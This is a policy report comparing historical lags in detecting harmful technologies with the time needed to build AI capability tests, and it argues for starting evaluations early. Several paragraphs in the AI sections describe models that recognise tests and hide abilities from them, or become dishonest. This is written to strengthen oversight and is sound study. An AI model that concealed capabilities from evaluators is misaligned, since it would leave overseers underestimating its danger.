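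The Soviet bomb is an exception to the usual order, because the monitoring instrument came first. Ogburn had allowed for this possibility but thought it required a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. The Americans planned their network, but their predictions were poor, since intelligence analysts expected the bomb years later than it came. The network was ready in time because the Air Force did not wait for the date the analysts considered most likely.

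*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, and argues that the concept let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Measuring cultural lag requires deciding when a society should have changed its rules, which Ogburn admitted was often a matter of opinion. A detection lag is easier to defend because it runs between two actual events. But a long lag is a failure only if earlier detection would have been worth the cost, and that is still a judgement.

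David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in 1980. His dilemma of control is that people can easily change a new technology but do not yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and for control.

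PCBs fit the dilemma well. Industry had used them for 37 years before a chemist identified them in wildlife, and by then they had spread through the environment. AIG's credit default swaps fit too, because regulators understood their total size only when the company was about to fail. The dilemma explains less about arsenic and defeat devices, where monitoring came late even though the necessary knowledge was available early. People already knew that arsenic was poisonous, and EPA had banned defeat devices decades before Volkswagen installed them in its diesels.

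Detection is one way out of the dilemma, because an early instrument provides knowledge while the technology is still easy to control. Collingridge proposed other remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. One is to keep several technical options open so that society doesn't depend on a single technology. Another is to choose designs that still perform tolerably if a decision turns out to be wrong. Storing samples is similar, since it lets a laboratory correct an earlier result once it has a better test.

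The third theory is what Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, they argue that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down. Legislatures often act only after a crisis, and may then not return to the subject for years or decades.

Laws can also go out of date because legislators write them as if nothing will change. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states with too much ozone in the air. It tied these requirements to the ozone standard of the time, although the same law required EPA to review that standard every five years. When EPA changed the standard in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and lawsuits followed.

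Several cases fit the claim that new monitoring requires a crisis. EPA began to test cars on the road after the Volkswagen scandal, and Congress made swap reporting compulsory after the financial crisis. The claim that the gap is growing is harder to test, because the table omits most of the recent technologies with very long lags, which are still undetected or unfinished. The median lag in the table is 35 years for cases that began before 1985 and 3 years for later ones, but this does not refute the claim, since a technology that appeared in 2007 cannot yet have a lag of 35 years.

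A lag can also get shorter in years but longer relative to the technology. Two years was a small part of the time lead arsenate was in use, but AI models go through several generations in two years.

### Withdrawn medicines as a larger sample

Medicines offer a much larger sample than 15 cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of suspected harm, almost all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, the researchers looked for the year of launch, the first published report of the harmful reaction, and the first withdrawal in any country.

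| Interval | All 462 medicines: median (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median (middle half) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two medians do not add up to the third, because the medicine in the middle of one ranking is usually not in the middle of another. The division between these intervals resembles the one between finding a problem and acting on it. They are not strictly detection lags, though, because a published report is a form of recognition and a withdrawal is a decision about what to do.

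Onakpoya and colleagues found that medicines whose harm was discovered quickly did not leave the market any sooner after the first report. Similarly, in the historical cases, a short method lag often preceded a long deployment lag. Finding harm faster shortened the total time but did not make the authorities act faster once they knew.

One reason is that early evidence was weak. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was reports on individual patients, which can rarely prove that a medicine caused the harm. Regulators may have waited for better studies that nobody was carrying out. Withdrawals also varied by country. Companies or regulators withdrew only 43 of the medicines worldwide, and 179 in just one country. For patients elsewhere, the lag was longer than the table indicates or has not ended.

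Regulators had approved most of the products in the study as safe enough to sell, but in 31% of the cases where the product was launched after 1960, at least five years passed before anyone reported the reaction. Some reactions are too rare to appear reliably in a trial of a few thousand people, so they may be found only after the public starts using the product. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of seeing no cases (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰).

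The shorter intervals after 1960 are partly a statistical effect. The search for withdrawals ended in 2014, so a medicine launched in 2005 could be counted only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, compared with more than 50 years for one launched in 1960. Better reporting systems probably shortened the intervals too, but the two effects are hard to separate in these data.

The sample also includes only medicines that were withdrawn, so it misses any harmful ones still on sale. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 2% of the new drugs approved in the United States between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn, though most of the others are presumably safe enough. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of histories that includes asbestos and PCBs, has a stronger form of this bias because it concentrates on hazards for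 which people ignored early warnings. It is useful for studying why that happened, but not for estimating a typical delay.

### Missing cases and uncertain dates

Fame affects which lags people study. A long delay that ends in a scandal leaves investigations, court cases and books, while an instrument that works from the first day may leave only a technical report. This makes lags look longer than they are. But undiscovered cases are missing too, which makes lags look shorter. Nobody can tell which effect is greater.

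Aidinoff and Kaiser warn against relying on a single famous precedent, such as the Manhattan Project, and recommend comparing several, including how each differs from the present. This reduces the risk that one unusual case will determine the answer, but the chosen cases are still not a random sample.

Unfinished lags cause a more predictable error. The table below gives the average lag for four doping cases, with and without the one whose lag has not ended.

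| Case | Lag used |
|---|---:|
| CERA | 1.25 years |
| THG | 4 years |
| EPO | 13.5 years |
| Transfusion of own blood | At least 40 years |
| Average without transfusions | 6.3 years |
| Average with transfusions | At least 14.7 years |

Leaving out the unfinished case cuts the average lag by more than half. The average with that case included, 14.7 years, is a minimum. If laboratories introduced a direct test for such transfusions in 2034, the lag for that case would be 50 years and the average would be 17.2. The median for all four cases is 8.75 years however long the unfinished lag becomes, but it would fall to 4 years if that case were dropped.

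Start dates can matter just as much. Glyphosate's lag is at least 42 years if measured from its first sale, but only about 20 if measured from the mid-1990s, when its use began to grow rapidly. EPO's lag would be nine years instead of 12 to 15 if the cycling federation's 1997 limit on red blood cells counted as an instrument. This report doesn't count it because exceeding the limit did not prove that a rider had taken EPO.

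The comparison between EPO and CERA holds under such changes. If athletes already had CERA in May 2006, as one unconfirmed newspaper report implied, and routine detection began only in early 2009, the lag would be less than three years, still far below even the nine-year figure for EPO. The ranking in the middle of the table is less certain. Credit default swaps could come before or after EPO, depending on which year in the 1990s counts as their first real use.

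## What the record implies for AI evaluation timelines

For AI, the length of a detection lag matters mainly because models keep improving while it lasts. Overshoot is how far a capability has risen past a threshold by the time someone detects the crossing. If testers start work only when a model crosses the threshold, the simplest estimate is

overshoot = time to build the test × rate of progress.

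The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a test took 18 months to build, the best score would rise 21 points before the test was ready. That is roughly twice the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3, which scored about 147 seven months later.

A head start reduces the overshoot. If work on the same test began a year before the crossing, the test would be six months late, with an overshoot of 7 points. In the historical cases where someone paid for monitoring early, the median lag was two years, which corresponds to an overshoot of 28 points.

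Progress may now be faster than 14 points a year. In 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says they rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 after, on Anthropic's own version of the index. At 29 points a year, an 18-month test would be about 44 points behind. The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9-fold in METR's main analysis but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

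### How long an evaluation takes to build

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, estimates the cost of extending METR's time-horizon test. Suppose METR wants 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and has two people attempt each one to establish the human time. That requires

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

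of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the design of the tasks. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000.

Money can shorten part of this work, since ten full-time specialists could complete 3,200 hours in eight weeks. But someone has to write and check the tasks first, and according to the essay, models may saturate a benchmark before it is finished. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the 32-hour tasks in the essay's example would have been a large step up at the time. By November the best models could already finish even longer ones.

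Other kinds of evaluation also take months. The essay's example is a study of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews.

These figures suggest that a well-funded team can extend an existing method in a few months. A new kind of test could take a year or more, especially if the testers first have to find money and staff. Eighteen months is therefore a cautious planning assumption and not a measured average.

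Testers also have to guess how difficult a test will need to be by the time it is ready. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) conceded that this already seemed much too conservative. By then METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the test. A test designed for Cotra's median forecast would have been too easy well before the end of the year.

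### A model of imperfect tests

The simple sum assumes that a test detects the capability as soon as it exists. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that can miss. Their model works as follows:

1. Danger lies on a single scale, y. An AI system has a true level of danger, y_t, which rises over time and which nobody can observe directly.
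2. Testers have tests for different levels of danger. A system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. It may also fail tests below that level, so testers can miss a danger.
3. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which testers detect danger around level y. Over a very small step dy, the chance of detection is r(y) × dy. (Unlike the sensitivity of a doping test, this is a rate per point and can exceed 1.)
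4. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test succeeded.

Suppose that y\* is the threshold. Testers overlook the crossing only if every test between y\* and y_t misses. The chance of a miss is 1 − r(y) × dy for each small step, and multiplying these chances together gives an exponential. The chance that testers have detected the crossing is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy),

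with the integral taken from y\* to y_t.

If the sensitivity r is constant, the mean overshoot is 1/r. At a sensitivity of 0.2 per point, the mean overshoot is 5 points, and testers still miss 13.5% of crossings, or e^(−2), by 10 points above the threshold. If no tests exist for the first 14 points above the threshold, the mean overshoot rises to 19 points, about 16 months of progress at 14 points a year. The table shows variations.

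| Gap without tests | Sensitivity after the gap | Mean overshoot | Time at 14 points a year | Still missed after 10 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.2 | 5 points | 4 months | 13.5% |
| None | 0.4 | 2.5 points | 2 months | 1.8% |
| 7 points | 0.2 | 12 points | 10 months | 55% |
| 14 points | 0.2 | 19 points | 16 months | 100% |
| 14 points | 0.4 | 16.5 points | 14 months | 100% |

With a 14-point gap, doubling the sensitivity reduces the mean overshoot by 2.5 points, while halving the gap reduces it by 7. In this example, having a test ready earlier helps more than making it more sensitive.

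The index is only an illustration, because it measures general capability, not danger, and its points need not be equal steps in real ability. The 14 points without tests could therefore include several new dangers or none. Capability also rises in jumps. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, so even a perfect test could detect a threshold crossing several points late.

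### What the simulations add

In their examples, Bova and colleagues used a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared strong testers with weak ones, whose detection rate was a quarter as high. The strong testers took an average of 0.5 steps to detect that danger had crossed the threshold, and the weak ones took 1.5. The weak testers missed just under 10% of crossings altogether.

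When both groups ran out of good tests at level 6, just above the threshold, the strong testers still detected about 90% of crossings, but the weak testers now missed 40%. The weak testers' average lag still fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it included only the crossings they detected. Average lag can therefore fall even when testing gets worse. When the threshold was above the level where good tests ran out, both groups missed more than 80% of crossings.

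In another simulation, competing developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut spending on new ones as pressure to release models grows. Estimates of danger stay accurate for a while but become far too low just past the threshold, by which time their earlier accuracy may have convinced people that they understood the danger. The simulation shows what would follow from such cuts but is not evidence that developers will make them.

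Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who concentrate on the frontier base the difficulty of their next tests on estimates that are already too low, so the error grows. Those who test only for a distant threshold cannot see models approaching it, and may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening. METR's latest time-horizon update is broadly in line with this advice, since it added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

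The model's most doubtful assumption is that tests miss independently of one another. An AI system that recognises tests might hide an ability from all of them. If the chance of this is 10% in the first row of the table, testers still miss 22% of crossings after 10 points, and adding similar tests cannot bring that share below 10%. Real tests also produce false alarms, and dangers do not lie on a single scale.

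The sensitivity of real evaluations is also unknown. Bova and colleagues could not calculate r(y) from published work by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and they left a full case study to later research. Their model is therefore better evidence for starting early and avoiding gaps than for any particular number of months.

### Reasons to expect a shorter or a longer lag

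AI is easier to monitor than the historical cases in some ways. A developer can copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times under slightly different conditions. Testing doesn't use up a model the way it uses up a urine sample, so if the developer keeps a copy, researchers can apply a new test to it years later and find out roughly when a capability first appeared.

AI can also do some of the testers' work. METR used the free computing from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, and its February report mentions automated analysis of records left by coding agents. Designing tests is harder for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to propose new evaluations for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful.

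That may change soon, but AI that speeds up test-building will probably speed up AI development too. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the time to build a test has to fall by 47% just to keep the overshoot the same.

Other features of AI lengthen the lag. Models can recognise tests, and developers replace models within months. There is also no reference standard for a behaviour that no model has yet shown. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and check whether a monitor detects it, much as the United States used its own nuclear tests to prepare to detect Soviet ones. But a model trained to be dishonest may be a poor guide to one that becomes dishonest without such training, just as the first underground test in Nevada was a poor guide to later ones.

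Even full access for outside testers does not give the public full evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

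On balance, lags for AI capabilities should be much shorter in years than those for steroids or glyphosate, but they could still be long compared with the life of a model. Being able to copy and access a model helps less with behaviour that the model hides, because a test it recognises may give the same reassuring result every time.

### Whether the historical cases are a fair comparison

Athletes who doped, malware authors and Volkswagen hid what they were doing, whereas a small number of known AI companies test their own products and publish many of the results. A better comparison might be aircraft or nuclear power stations, whose makers have to justify their safety in advance. Bova and colleagues mention proposals for a similar "safety case" for AI, in which the developer uses evidence and structured argument to justify that a model is safe enough to release.

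This objection is a good reason not to apply the historical lags directly to AI, but it is a weaker argument against using the cases to identify causes of delay, because several of those causes have already appeared in AI. Models detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, and the false police tip went unreported for two months.

Testing before sale also misses some problems in established industries, as the withdrawn medicines show. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so inspectors can learn from early faults, but AI developers may replace a model before anyone has investigated its faults.

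The historical cases could also make AI look easier to monitor than it is. None of them involved a technology that improved as quickly as AI, and AI models, unlike drugs and pesticides, may be able to detect when they are being tested.

### Early access for testers

CERA suggests that early access helps if a suitable test already exists. The closest American equivalent is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can also ask during development whether a model qualifies. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security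 Executive Order* (2026).

At 14 points a year, the index rises by little more than one point in 30 days. Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests but not to develop new ones. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic would have fitted into 90 days but not 30, although it covered a whole company rather than a single model. WADA, by comparison, had about three years to prepare for CERA.

The order's narrow coverage is a bigger weakness. It bases a model's designation on its hacking ability, which the government measures with classified benchmarks. A model that could help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking might not be designated. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) explains that outsiders cannot check how the framework works in practice because the government has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's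 secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework.

### A duty to test before release

The glyphosate and Volkswagen diesel cases showed that a duty to test is not enough on its own. A useful duty for AI developers might be to show that standard monitors still work on each new model. European regulators already ask something similar of pesticide makers.

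Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. It does not set a minimum amount of time for outside testers.

In the United States, the executive order rules out a mandatory licence, but three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as the one that would require approval before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that its July version included independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The bill's sponsors have since revised it. None of the three had become law by early December.

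External audits may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors can reduce a developer's influence over the results, but they can only run tests that already exist.

### Stored records and checks in real use

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Incident reporting helps only once someone has noticed an incident, but stored records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time, as frozen urine and old download reports did.

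For AI, this would mean keeping old models and logs of what agents did, so that researchers could apply new monitors to them. Routine monitoring of agents began up to two years after companies first sold them, so keeping logs for only 90 days would not be enough. Longer storage raises privacy concerns because the logs contain users' private material. A rule could limit this problem by requiring storage only of agents' actions on outside systems, or by giving only approved investigators access to the logs.

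The diesel case also supports measurement outside the official test. The SAFE AI Act, the third proposal before Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could compare test results with a model's behaviour in everyday use. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the current trend would add another 21 points in that time.

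All these measures aim to detect a crossing sooner. Slowing progress would also reduce overshoot. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Bova and colleagues suggest requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if tests have been underestimating danger and models are approaching a threshold. But slower progress would delay useful applications, and a limit in one country might have less effect if developers elsewhere ignored it.

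### How much time the forecasts leave

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly define this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

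Their main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which included a guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR called that figure very uncertain. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in their forecasts. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now believe had occurred by November. A revision this large is a reason to doubt any single forecast date, which could be too early or too late.

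Some evidence points to slower progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that, on the measures that could be checked, progress was about 65% as fast as the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. That estimate was later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

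Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam finds that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. If real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the recent pace on METR's test, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months. It could take longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolations. In that case, models might cross a threshold on a benchmark well before they could do the same work in practice.

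The table shows the latest date for starting a test, worked backwards from each of several forecasts. The first three rows use forecasts made with different methods in Lifland and colleagues' November update. The last row uses the median forecast in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow and that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about three years.

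| Forecast | Expected arrival | Latest start for an 18-month test | Latest start for a 6-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, model fitted to the recent speed-up | February 2027 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, simple trend in research skill | July 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, trend in reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
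| Artificial general intelligence | Early 2029 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |

If the capability arrives in 2027, an 18-month test started now would not be ready in time, but some shorter projects could be. If it arrives in mid-2028, work on an 18-month test has to begin now.

The dates in the table are medians, so a test begun at the latest date for its row would have only about an even chance of being ready in time, even if the forecast were sound. Testers who want better odds have to begin earlier, as the builders of the 1949 air-sampling network did. A test begun early may measure the wrong form of a capability and need rebuilding, but a government or a leading developer could afford several such mistakes, even if human trials cost a million dollars or more.
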